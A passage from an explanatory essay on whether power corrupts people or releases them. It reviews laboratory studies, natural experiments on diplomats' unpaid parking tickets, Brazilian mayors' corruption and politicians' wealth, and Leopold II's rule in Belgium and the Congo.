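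The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Maner and Case describe twelve experiments of this kind, all connected with their research group, and report the predicted result in every one. If each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all twelve would succeed only about 7% of the time. Each result also depends on a combination of personality and circumstances, and such combined effects usually take many more participants to detect than a simple difference between two groups. Some failed experiments may have gone unpublished.

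Even if the results are right, they don't show that security makes leaders good. The secure leaders in these experiments had little to gain from harming their groups. Hoeft and Mill's punishers were just as secure, and most exploited others because it paid. Security removes a leader's need to defend their position, but it also removes the fear of dismissal and doesn't reduce greed.

Fear of losing power might also encourage greed. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2022), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, argue that leaders who expect to lose power may take its benefits while they can, particularly in competitive workplaces. In a loose parallel, punishers' contributions dropped by about 4 tokens in the final round of Hoeft and Mill's game, while other players' dropped by less than 2. The punishers knew the game was about to end, though they hadn't become insecure.

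### Respect and moral identity

People can hold power without getting much respect. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky (2012) varied power and status separately and let participants choose tasks for a partner. Participants with power but low status chose more demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, than those with any other combination. The researchers reasoned that low status hurts and that power frees people to act on the hurt, which would be a release effect. This is only one experiment, but it fits the broader finding that people with higher status tend to behave less unethically.

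It need not conflict with the bicycle experiment, where students who recalled undeserved power were hard on themselves, because respect comes from other people, while the students were describing their own beliefs about what they deserved. A parking warden may feel entitled to his authority and also know that drivers despise him, and that combination could be worse than either alone.

Character may matter too. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, studied moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with less self-interested behaviour among people with a strong moral identity and more among people with a weak one. Feeling powerful also made the first group more likely to notice that a situation raised a moral question, and the second group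 less likely. For example, a manager with a strong moral identity might notice that a generous expenses policy raises a question of fairness to colleagues, while one with a weak moral identity might see only the personal benefit.

Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010), in *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, similarly concluded from two experiments and a survey that power affects how much leaders rely on their own beliefs or on outside cues, but doesn't by itself make them selfish.

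These results support a release effect, but in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, honesty did little to stop leaders from becoming more selfish as they gained power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so both results could be right. Bendahan's experiment is still the more demanding test, because it gave leaders more actual control and real money to take, while DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power.

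| Condition | Effect on powerful people | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the power is deserved | More hypocrisy | Weak: small groups and an imagined offence |
| Having to explain decisions | Less self-serving behaviour | Moderate: a clear experiment, with similar results in surveys |
| Visible conduct, without penalties | Less abuse on average | Moderate: one experiment with 96 punishers |
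| Insecure power and risk-taking | Unclear | Mixed results |
| Insecure power and talented subordinates | More sabotage by leaders who want control | Suggestive: many experiments, mostly from one research group |
| Power without respect | More demeaning treatment of others | Weak: one experiment |
| Strong moral identity | Less self-interest when feeling powerful | Suggestive: one survey and one experiment, in tension with the results on honesty |

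## Diplomats, mayors and legislators under weak enforcement

Diplomats, mayors and legislators hold power for years, and some could go to prison for what they do in office, whereas leaders in laboratory experiments hold power for about an hour and risk little more than embarrassment. Researchers study these officials using natural experiments created by changes in the law and by elections decided by a few dozen votes.

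### Parking tickets nobody had to pay

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking tickets because diplomatic immunity prevented the city from making them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance.

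In October 2002 the State Department let New York City take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city did this to cars from 30 countries as a warning to others. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries before and after the change.

| Mission | Diplomats in 1998 | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
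|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 33 | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 16 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 29 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 52 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 47 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The average Kuwaiti diplomat left about one ticket unpaid every working day. After the change, unpaid tickets fell by more than 98% across all missions. Fisman and Miguel's model still implied a fall of about 97% when they counted paid tickets too, which suggests that diplomats were parking illegally less often, not just paying more of their tickets. The main weakness of this before-and-after comparison is that it has no group of drivers unaffected by the new rule. Tickets had already dropped once, after the attacks of September 2001, but the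 second drop was much larger and came just as enforcement began, so it is hard to think of another cause.

Before 2002, 22 missions averaged fewer than 0.05 unpaid parking tickets per diplomat a year, even though nobody could make them pay. This suggests that penalties are not all that matters. Two of the missions, Oman and Turkey, got plenty of tickets but paid them, which is also a kind of rule-following. A few others were so small that the two legal spaces each mission had at the United Nations may have been enough. The 20 missions other than Oman and Turkey had about 290 of the roughly 1,700 diplomats in the city, or one in six.

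Fisman and Miguel attribute much of the difference between missions to norms that diplomats brought from home. Diplomats from countries that experts rate as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. In their model, a country rated like Nigeria had about five times as many unpaid tickets as one rated like Norway. Enforcement mattered far more, cutting unpaid tickets by a factor of about 80 in the same model. A country's rating is a poor guide to any one mission, since the simple correlation between ratings and tickets was only 0.18. Kuwait had a fairly clean rating and the worst record, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor ratings and no unpaid tickets.

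The biggest objection to the norms explanation is that some diplomats may have feared punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, few of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting didn't leave sooner than others. A former city official who had dealt with the missions in the 1980s also recalled that the missions rarely, if ever, punished anyone over tickets. This evidence doesn't rule out private warnings from ambassadors. Corrupt governments might also send their less honest officials to New York, a selection effect that Fisman and Miguel couldn't test rigorously.

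Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed, and the proportional rise was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries. The rate of increase is unclear. Fisman and Miguel write that tickets rose by 8.4% with each extra month, which would multiply them by 2.6 in a year. But their table uses the logarithm of months, which would mean tickets rose by only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled.

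Fisman and Miguel suggest that living without enforcement partly weakened diplomats' attachment to the norms of their home countries, which would be a change effect. A simpler possibility is that diplomats learned they would not be punished. Someone who forgets to pay a first ticket and faces no consequences learns that the penalty is lower than expected, but may have the same values as before. The steeper rise among diplomats from less corrupt countries was also no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with his or her own earlier record.

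### Mayors who can't run again

Brazilian mayors have much more control over other people than immunity from parking fines gives a diplomat, because they and local councils decide how to spend large federal transfers for schools, clinics and roads. In 2002 and 2003, the town of Itapetinga received $110,000 for school lunches and invited bids for 16 contracts. The town posted 12 of the invitations an hour before the deadline, and each drew only one bid, from a firm owned by the mayor's brother.

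Federal auditors found this through a programme that began in May 2003 and chooses municipalities by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or more in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents. The lottery makes the evidence of corruption unusually trustworthy, because a mayor can't keep the auditors away and the government can't send them only to its opponents.

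Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 municipalities to estimate the share of audited federal money involved in rigged contracts, theft or inflated bills. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so the 270 first-term mayors could seek re-election, while the 206 second-term mayors had to sit out the next election. Only 12% of the second-term mayors won the office back in 2008. Corruption involved 5.5% of the money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimated that the share was 27% lower under first-term mayors.

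Their explanation doesn't require anyone's character to change. Suppose a corrupt first-term mayor can steal an amount *r*, but voters will remove the mayor for doing so. A second term would bring average takings of μ and other satisfactions of office worth *E*. The mayor discounts these future benefits by a factor δ, which is less than 1, and turns the money down if *r* ≤ δ(μ + *E*). If μ and *E* are each worth $50,000 and δ is 0.8, a first-term mayor will refuse $60,000 and take $90,000. In a second term, the same mayor can't run for re-election and will take either amount.

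The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but it didn't decide which mayors were in their second term. Voters did that, so the gap between the two groups could have three parts:

second-term corruption − first-term corruption = lost incentive + experience + ability

Second-term mayors have had more time to learn how to steal. They have also won at least two elections, and people who are good at winning votes may be good at fraud. Towns that re-elect their mayors may also differ from other towns, perhaps because their voters tolerate more corruption. Ferraz and Finan addressed these possibilities by changing which first-term mayors they compared with second-term mayors. In the table, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least roughly twice its standard error.

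| First-term mayors in the comparison | Rival explanation | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, adjusting for differences between mayors and towns | Measured differences | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Those who had narrowly beaten a sitting mayor | Different towns | 2.8 to 4.7 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| Those who later won re-election | Ability | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Those whose background predicted re-election | Ability | 3.4 | 1.8 |
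| Those who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Those who had been mayor or councillor before | Experience | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The gap never disappears, although some estimates are too imprecise to rely on alone. The comparison with mayors who later won re-election probably exaggerates it, because the audit reports influenced voters. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2006) estimated that publishing the audits cut mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. First-term mayors who won re-election after their audits were published were therefore likely to be less corrupt than average. For this reason, Ferraz and Finan also used a comparison group of mayors whose backgrounds predicted re-election, whether or not they won.

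*Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, a draft by Ferraz and Finan (2007), reported 57% more corruption under mayors in their last term. This is the published article's adjusted gap of 2.7 percentage points expressed as a relative difference, since 7.4% is 57% more than 4.7%.

Experience is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, and Ferraz and Finan concede that they can't fully reject it. Their best evidence against it concerns offences that voters rarely notice, such as badly stored medicine or contracts with too few bidders where the work still got done. If mayors learned to cheat with experience, second-term mayors should commit more of these offences too, but they committed about as many as first-term mayors. First-term mayors also won more federal grants for visible public works as the next election approached. In the election year they were 14 percentage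 points more likely than second-term mayors to get one, which their lack of experience can't easily explain.

In towns with no local newspaper or radio station, second-term mayors were almost 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors, while in towns with one the gap was 1.4 points. But first-term mayors were more corrupt where there were local media. Ferraz and Finan suggest that crooked mayors who expect to be exposed anyway gain nothing by behaving well before the election, and that voters then remove them, so the mayors who reach a second term are more honest.

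### What an audit does to later corruption

By February 2015 the auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the repeat visits to estimate the effect of an earlier audit. Among towns drawn in the same lottery, chance had decided which had been audited before, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The auditors found 8% less corruption in the towns with an earlier audit. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police raid or a mayor's conviction, by 20%.

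Voters could have caused the fall by removing corrupt mayors after the first audit. To separate this from deterrence, Avis and colleagues looked at mayors who were audited twice in a single term, with no election in between. Corruption in their towns was 12.7% lower than in towns without an earlier audit. Second-term mayors also seemed to respond about as much as first-term mayors, though they could not seek re-election. In a statistical model of the whole process, fear of legal consequences accounted for 72% of the reduction. The estimates for these subgroups are imprecise, so the exact share deserves little weight.

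Avis and colleagues checked whether audits teach mayors to hide corruption better, which would undermine this result. They found no shift between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated bills after an audit, and no sign that auditors found less when they returned to the same areas of spending. Mayors also can't easily predict which programmes the next team will examine. News of audits reached neighbouring towns too. Each audit reduced corruption by about 7.5% in neighbouring towns with an AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

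The 8% reduction is far smaller than the 98% fall in unpaid parking tickets. This is probably because a mayor had only about a 9% to 26% chance of being audited during a four-year term, depending on the state, whereas the city already had records of diplomats' unpaid tickets. Studies in which audits became more likely found larger effects. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Benjamin Olken in Indonesian villages, where 24% of reported spending on an infrastructure project was missing. Telling villages that an audit was certain cut the missing share by 8 percentage points, or about a third. In another experiment, in Brazil, raising the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of contracts involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

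### Does conduct worsen with tenure?

If power slowly changes people, mayors' conduct should worsen with time in office even when the threat of losing re-election or being audited stays the same. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci, 2017) tests whether longer tenure leads to worse public contracts in Italian municipalities. Firms there compete for public works by offering discounts on a price set by the town, so more bidders and bigger discounts save taxpayers money.

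Coviello and Gagliarducci first compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. But a mayor who wins a final term has both served longer and lost the incentive of re-election, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. They therefore also used a 1993 reform that introduced a two-term limit but allowed mayors already in office to seek one extra term. As a result, some mayors served longer for a reason unrelated to how well they governed.

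In both comparisons, when mayors had been in office longer, fewer firms bid, the winning discounts were smaller, and local firms and repeat winners got more of the contracts. Coviello and Gagliarducci think mayors and local firms may gradually come to collude.

This is better evidence of decline over time than anything from the laboratory, where leaders whose power stayed the same did not become more selfish. But a firm needs time to find out whether a mayor is willing to collude. A mayor who would have accepted a favour on his first day may wait six years before anyone trusts him enough to offer it. The Brazilian results don't contradict this, because a former mayor who returns after a break may have lost such contacts. Ferraz and Finan's comparison with experienced first-term mayors could therefore miss part of the effect of unbroken tenure.

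### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Candidates for Indian state assemblies must declare their assets each time they run. Many run repeatedly, as the election watchdog ADR points out, so anyone can calculate how much richer a politician became between two elections. Runners-up are a fairer comparison for winners than ordinary citizens are, but a candidate who wins by 30 points may still differ a lot from the runner-up.

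In very close races, most of that difference should disappear. If 100,000 people vote and a candidate wins by 100 votes, 51 of them switching sides would have changed the result. A broken-down bus or a rainstorm in one village could have changed it too. No candidate can control the vote that precisely, so across many such races the winners and losers should be about equally rich, honest and ambitious on average. How the losers fare later then shows roughly what would have happened to the winners without office. This comparison fails if someone can rig the count in tight races, because the winners would then be the candidates with the best access to the ballot boxes.

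Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, compared winners and runners-up from the same constituency who both ran again in the next election. The matched pairs contain 1,140 candidates, according to *Essays in Finance and Economics* (Schulz, 2014), a dissertation that includes the study. Winners' assets grew 3–5% a year faster than those of runners-up, and the difference held in close races. If two candidates start with a million rupees each, and one's assets grow by 10% a year and the other's by 14%, they have about 1.6 million and 1.9 million after a five-year term.

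The premium was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers. In an earlier draft, Fisman and colleagues estimated that ministers' assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of losing candidates. Ministers control many contracts and licences, while ordinary state assembly members control few, so this pattern suggests that the money comes mostly from power over decisions and only a little from official salaries.

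The main problem with this estimate is that researchers see a second declaration only from candidates who run again. The estimate would be too low if winners who became suspiciously rich chose to retire, or if the losers who could afford another campaign were those whose businesses did well. Candidates also report their own assets and can hide them, for example by putting a house in a cousin's name. On the other hand, some of the gain may be legal. In *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, Bhavnani found a similar premium of 4–6% a year, but judged that only 4–9% of winners had gained more than they could have earned legitimately. He called the results "arguably modest and statistically fragile".

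*The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) gives the newest estimate, applying the same method to Brazilian mayoral elections between 2008 and 2024. In the full sample, the wealth of mayors and runners-up grew at about the same rate, 11–12% a year. A stricter comparison of matched pairs gave mayors an advantage of 4–5 percentage points, but this result was not robust. In towns with weak oversight and administration, mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 points a year faster than that of runners-up, and in towns with no local radio news it grew 6 to 8 points faster. Where oversight was strong, mayors' wealth grew no faster than that of runners-up, or grew more slowly.

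Elections decided who became mayor in this study, but good oversight was not randomly assigned to towns. Towns with a radio station may be richer or have more demanding voters. Bastos found that the mayors in the two kinds of town had similar characteristics, which makes it less likely that voters in well-run towns had picked better people. However, honesty is harder to compare than age or education, so the mayors could still have differed in how honest they were.

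Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, followed elite Indian civil servants through their careers instead of comparing different people. The value of their assets grew 10% a year faster after a transfer to an important ministry with influence over policy. Ambitious officials may work to get such transfers, so the timing isn't random. But these were the same people on fixed salaries before and after, so greater opportunity is a more natural explanation than a difference in the kind of person.

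### Changed conduct and changed character

These studies provide strong evidence of an incentive effect but much less evidence about selection, because the best of them were designed to remove it. Narrow losers wanted office as much as narrow winners did, so comparing the two can't show whether politicians as a group are greedier than the people they govern. The diplomats' tickets do suggest that the values and habits people bring to a post matter when nobody is checking, so a government that chose its officials well might need fewer penalties.

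It is harder to tell whether office changed anyone's character, because ticket records, audit reports and asset declarations show what people did but not why. A second-term mayor who steals may always have been willing to, or may have become greedier in office. If four years of power generally made mayors greedier, it should have done so in towns with a radio station too, but there Ferraz and Finan found little difference between the terms and Bastos found no enrichment. However, oversight might also restrain a mayor who has become greedier, hiding the change until the oversight stops.

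A direct test would measure politicians' honesty before their first election and again after they left office, for example with the dice task that predicted corruption among Indian civil servants. The diplomats nearly provided another test. Some had ignored tickets for years but stopped almost at once when they stood to lose their plates, as people do when only the penalty has changed. To learn whether those years had made them less honest, someone would have had to follow them to their next posting, in a city that still couldn't enforce its tickets.

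## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Diplomats in New York parked differently once the city could punish them. Leopold II of Belgium held power with and without such checks at the same time. He was constitutional king of Belgium from December 1865 until his death in December 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa more than 70 times the size of Belgium. He had to work with ministers and an elected parliament in Belgium, but no parliament or voter could overrule him in the Congo.

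In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2007) calls this a "nearly-perfect natural experiment". Leopold's upbringing, religion and personal history can't explain why he treated two populations so differently in the same years, so Bueno de Mesquita attributes the difference to institutions.

### King of the Belgians

Leopold II inherited more power than most constitutional monarchs had. His father had dismissed ministers, delayed signing bills he disliked and dissolved parliament when he saw fit. Leopold II himself twice removed cabinets whose policies he opposed. He still depended on an elected government, and he openly regretted that the constitution limited his power.

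Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with helping to make Belgium freer and richer. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and in 1886 Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment. An 1889 law, which he also supported, banned work for children under 12 and limited older children to 12 hours a day. Bueno de Mesquita also lists votes for all adult men, proportional representation and compulsory primary schooling.

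Some of this credit is undeserved. Belgium made primary schooling compulsory only in 1914, after Leopold's death. Under pressure from a general strike, Parliament gave all adult men the vote in 1893, and gave some men extra votes. Bueno de Mesquita also reports that Leopold's reign made Belgian energy use, a rough measure of economic activity, grow faster. But his equation implies slower growth under Leopold (0.02 a year on a logarithmic scale) than in the other years between 1830 and 1991 (0.04). The safer conclusion is that Belgian governments did fairly well for their time, and that Leopold often supported them.

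### Owner of the Congo

Leopold wanted a colony more than twenty years before he got one. *The king's most eloquent campaigner* (Vandersmissen, 2011) describes how, as crown prince in the early 1860s, he travelled to study possible colonies and collected reports on how to run them. Most Belgian politicians thought colonies expensive and dangerous, so he acted as a private individual. In 1876 he hosted a geographical conference in Brussels and presented his plans for Africa as humanitarian and scientific. By 1885 the European powers and the United States had accepted his claim to the Congo, partly because he promised free trade and an end to the slave trade.

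For the first few years his officials relied mostly on existing African trade networks, though they also plundered and forced people to work. The state lost money, and Leopold went deeper into debt. The pneumatic tyre then greatly increased demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared "vacant" land and everything that grew on it to be state property. The state collected rubber itself in some areas and leased others to private companies.

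*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how two of the largest companies, Abir and Anversoise, operated from 1892 to 1906. Leopold was a majority shareholder in both. European agents listed the men in each village and required each man to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax. Men around the village of Baringa spent about 10 of every 14 days in the forest collecting it. The agents earned more when their posts produced more.

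Armed sentries lived in the villages to enforce the quotas. If a man fell short, they could whip him, kill him, or hold his family hostage until he delivered. They also imprisoned chiefs, including 44 in July 1902 from the villages around one post. If people resisted, the sentries could call in the Force Publique, the colony's army, in which European officers commanded African soldiers. The state recruited many of these soldiers by "liberating" slaves and then enlisting them.

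Officers demanded a human hand for every bullet used, to prevent soldiers from wasting ammunition. Soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them. According to one missionary, a soldier said that a commissioner had promised shorter service to men who brought in plenty of hands. Some soldiers cut hands from people who were still alive, including children.

Leopold never visited the Congo. He demanded revenue and left his officials to decide how to get it, but he did not order mutilations. A decree of November 1903 limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, found that the decree had little effect. Officials in Brussels had made clear that they expected revenue to keep rising.

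Missionaries, traders and former officials had been reporting atrocities since the 1890s. In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement wrote a detailed report, and from 1904 the Congo Reform Association, led by the journalist Edmund Morel, publicised the abuses. Leopold had to send a commission of inquiry, and many Africans testified before it. Its 1905 report confirmed much of what Casement had written. The Belgian parliament began the annexation process in 1906, and the Congo became a Belgian colony on 15 November 1908.

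### How many people died

Estimates of the fall in population range from about 1.2 million to 10 million people. The highest, which Lowes and Montero take from the writer Adam Hochschild and the historian Jan Vansina, covers 1880 to 1920 and amounts to half the population.

The population loss is hard to estimate, mainly because nobody counted the Congo's inhabitants in 1885. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley put the population at 27 million, but according to Kivilu (1974) he extrapolated this from 806,300 people. The historian Pierre-Luc Plasman, in the *Conclusions générales* of his doctoral thesis, considers 10 to 15 million more likely. Officials estimated the population at about 10 million in 1930. The loss would be 10 million if 20 million people had lived there in 1885, but only 2 million if 12 million had.

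The fall in population also reflects many deaths from sleeping sickness and smallpox, and a drop in births, so it does not measure how many people were murdered. The demographer Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the decline to infertility caused by disease. The Globalist's *Dateline Congo* (2010), adapted from a book by Bueno de Mesquita, suggests that the Force Publique may have murdered as many as ten million people, which treats the highest estimate of the whole decline as murder.

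But forced labour also made disease deadlier. Soldiers burned crops, villagers fled, and men who were collecting rubber could not tend their fields, so hunger and exhaustion left people more likely to die of an infection. Roes adds that the population fell sharply in some areas that the major epidemics did not reach. A lower estimate would therefore not make the system much less brutal. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) notes that it is still disputed whether the system amounted to genocide. Plasman thinks it did not, because the state wanted rubber and had no plan to exterminate the population.

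### Why a ruler might neglect most of his subjects

Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with selectorate theory, which he developed with Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing the privileges the leader hands out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy both groups are large. A dictator who holds rigged elections has a large selectorate but a small winning coalition, perhaps a few generals and party bosses.

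Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend. He can give $1 million each if he needs 100 supporters, but only $100 each if he needs a million. Suppose also that spending the money on roads and courts would benefit every citizen by $300. A million supporters would prefer the roads and courts, while 100 would prefer the cash. A ruler who needs only 100 supporters therefore has little reason to build anything for other citizens, even if he has nothing against them.

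The size of the selectorate determines how much the ruler can keep. If he picks his 100 supporters from 100,000 eligible people, a supporter who helps a rival take power might have only a one in a thousand chance of joining the new ruler's circle. Few would take that risk, so the ruler can pay them much less than $1 million and keep the rest. A leader who needs a million supporters out of two million can't rely on such loyalty. His supporters have an even chance of being in the next coalition, and they would enjoy the roads and courts either way.

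According to the theory, new autocrats are also at greater risk of removal than new democratic leaders, because their supporters don't yet know whether they can deliver the rewards. This risk gives even a ruthless autocrat a reason to govern like a democrat at first. Bueno de Mesquita reports that autocrats who survive about two years then face less risk of removal than democratic leaders do, and are free to show what they are really like. That would be a release effect delayed until the ruler feels safe.

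Leopold's reign in the Congo fits this timetable poorly. He turned to ruthless extraction between 1890 and 1892, at least five years after he took control, when he was short of money and demand for rubber was rising. His earlier restraint also had more to do with foreign governments, whose recognition he needed, than with supporters who might have replaced him.

### Four predictions and the comparison with Mobutu

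Bueno de Mesquita derived four hypotheses from the theory. Two concern the Congo after independence in 1960, including Mobutu Sese Seko's rule from 1965 to 1997.

| Hypothesis | What happened | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold would choose a government for the Congo that needed few supporters | He did | Other colonial powers also ruled Africans without their consent |
| Independent Congo would become a small-coalition regime after a couple of years, because copper and foreign aid could pay for it | Mobutu seized power in 1965 and soon ended competitive elections | Foreign governments helped to destroy the elected government |
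| Leopold would support effective public policies in Belgium, where he could not shrink the coalition | He mostly did | Voters could not remove a hereditary king |
| Leopold and Mobutu would both run corrupt regimes that neglected the public | Both did | Mobutu took over a country that Leopold and Belgium had shaped |

All four hypotheses fit the history reasonably well, but Bueno de Mesquita already knew that history when he wrote them, so the fit is weaker evidence for them than a correct forecast would be.

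Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first elected prime minister, took office in June 1960, and his enemies murdered him the following January. Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that the evidence points to American and Belgian complicity. The collapse of democracy therefore doesn't show what Lumumba would have done with copper revenue and a secure hold on power.

The third doesn't quite fit the theory's account of motives. Leopold's throne did not depend on winning elections, so he had less reason than a prime minister to fear the voters. He was probably limited by his need for ministers and parliament to get things done. Electoral support also doesn't easily explain the 1889 law on child labour. Under the old franchise only about 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and few of them had children in the mines. The 1886 riots in the industrial south are a more likely reason for the law.

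Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu to separate the effect of institutions from that of racism. Mobutu was Congolese, so racism towards his subjects can't explain why he stole enormous sums in foreign aid and had opponents killed. Incomes in Zaire were below the African average, and torture was more common than in most of Africa. Most of the continent had also lived under colonial rule, so he argues that colonialism and racism alone can't explain why Zaire did worse.

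This shows that a ruler can plunder a country without being racist, but racism may still have had a large effect under Leopold. Bueno de Mesquita attributes millions of deaths to Leopold and hundreds of thousands to Mobutu. If both had the same incentives, something else must explain a difference that large.

The two cases are also connected. Lowes and Montero compared places just inside and just outside the old rubber concessions, whose borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored. People from inside the concessions are now less educated, poorer and less healthy. Their village chiefs are 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, perhaps because the companies replaced resistant chiefs with compliant outsiders. Leopold's system left parts of the country with less accountable local leaders, which may have made it easier for later rulers to govern in the same way.

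### Different subjects as well as different rules

Leopold ruled both countries, but his subjects differed. The Belgians were white, lived around him and could strike, riot, write to newspapers and, in some cases, vote. The Congolese were black, lived thousands of kilometres away and had almost no way to reach the European public until missionaries and consuls passed on what they said. Any of these differences could have made him treat the Congolese worse, even under similar legal limits.

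Leopold also chose the Congo's institutions himself, whereas the diplomats in New York had no say over the new parking rule. He inherited Belgium's constitution, but he created a state in the Congo without one. If greed led him both to set up an unchecked government and to use it to exploit people, his character would explain part of what looks like the effect of institutions.

Leopold's reign in Belgium is fairly good evidence that a constitution can restrain a ruler who is capable of terrible things, because he was held back there by external limits. His rule in the Congo is much weaker evidence that removing such limits would make a decent ruler terrible, because he may never have been decent.

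One case also can't show how often unchecked rulers behave this way. Historians and political scientists remember Leopold partly because the contrast is so extreme. Bueno de Mesquita mentions only two other leaders of more than one country, Chiang Kai-shek and Boris Yeltsin, and does not examine their records. He also accepts that some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, have been civic-minded. In selectorate theory, a ruler who needs few supporters has money left over and can spend it on schools or palaces. The ruler's own motives therefore matter more when there are no checks.

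### Commercial pressure, weak control and racism

Roes thinks historians have paid too much attention to Leopold's greed. He lists seven causes of the violence, including pressure for revenue, a weak state, African resistance, racism and systems of slave raiding that colonial officials copied. Rubber collectors elsewhere suffered too. Companies in the French Congo adopted a similar concession system, and Casement later wrote a comparable report about the Amazon, where Leopold had no authority.

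Weak control from the centre made the commercial pressure more dangerous. The state had too few officials to supervise people scattered through the forest, so its agents relied on hostages, raids and terror. Plasman describes Leopold's government as a set of Russian dolls, with smaller autocrats inside the larger one. He notes that some officials and traders cooperated with local people to the benefit of both, while district commissioners such as Victor Fiévez, whose district became notorious for severed hands, ruled by terror. This variation suggests that character affected how officials used their power, although they also worked in different places and faced different amounts of resistance.

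Plasman explains the officials' brutality with ideas that Zimbardo drew from the Stanford prison experiment, which is unreliable evidence for them. But Plasman's evidence about bonuses, isolation and poor supervision comes from the archives and doesn't depend on the experiment.

Racism helped to justify the system and made it harder to stop. Officials claimed that forced labour would educate "lazy" Africans, and courts gave light penalties for crimes against them. One district commissioner wrote that if the people of one village cut down another rubber vine, he would exterminate them. Vandersmissen describes how scientists ranked peoples from "primitive" to "superior" and Belgium's ruling classes readily accepted the ranking. Those classes were best placed to restrain Leopold, so racism probably weakened both the checks on him and his officials' sympathy for their victims.

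Events after 1908 also suggest that more than one man was responsible. Belgian rule brought parliamentary oversight and gradually ended the worst physical abuse, as we would expect if incentives affect how rulers behave. But forced labour continued, and Roes finds little evidence that annexation immediately changed life in the Congo. In some areas the terror had already ended because the rubber had run out or people had fought back.

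### Did the Congo change Leopold?

The best evidence that Leopold changed comes from Pierre Orts, a Belgian diplomat. In his memoirs, which Plasman quotes, Orts called Leopold a great king of Belgium but wrote that in the Congo he had been two very different men at different times, one who founded a state and a later one who tried to get as much money out of it as he could. In the late 1890s Leopold was still angry about reports of atrocities, called for a "model state" and supported the prosecution of several officials. After the companies' profits fell in 1901, he did not carry the reforms through. He repeatedly denied that there were abuses and dismissed the campaign against them as a product of British frustration.

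Power may have hardened him, but his finances had also changed and he was growing old. Plasman estimates that he put about 40 million francs, out of a fortune of perhaps 50 million, into the Congo before it became profitable. He then handled between 90 and 110 million, spending much of it on grand buildings in Belgium and on securing an income for future kings, and relatively little on personal luxury. Plasman describes him in his last years as rigid and misanthropic, but people who have never ruled anyone can also become that way as they age.

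As crown prince, Leopold had already been impressed by the profits the Dutch made from compulsory crops in Java. He seems to have wanted a profitable colony worked by forced labour for decades before he ruled the Congo, which fits a release effect better than a change effect. His incentives then explain why he used forced labour in the Congo and not in Belgium. Belgian ministers and workers could obstruct him, while the Congolese could do so only by fleeing or revolting, which his officials met with more violence.

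If ruling the Congo made Leopold more callous, his conduct in Belgium might not have shown it, because the constitution still limited what he could do there. No one can tell whether any such change would have lasted once he lost that power, because he died thirteen months after Belgium took the Congo from him.

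## Monarchs and dictators compared

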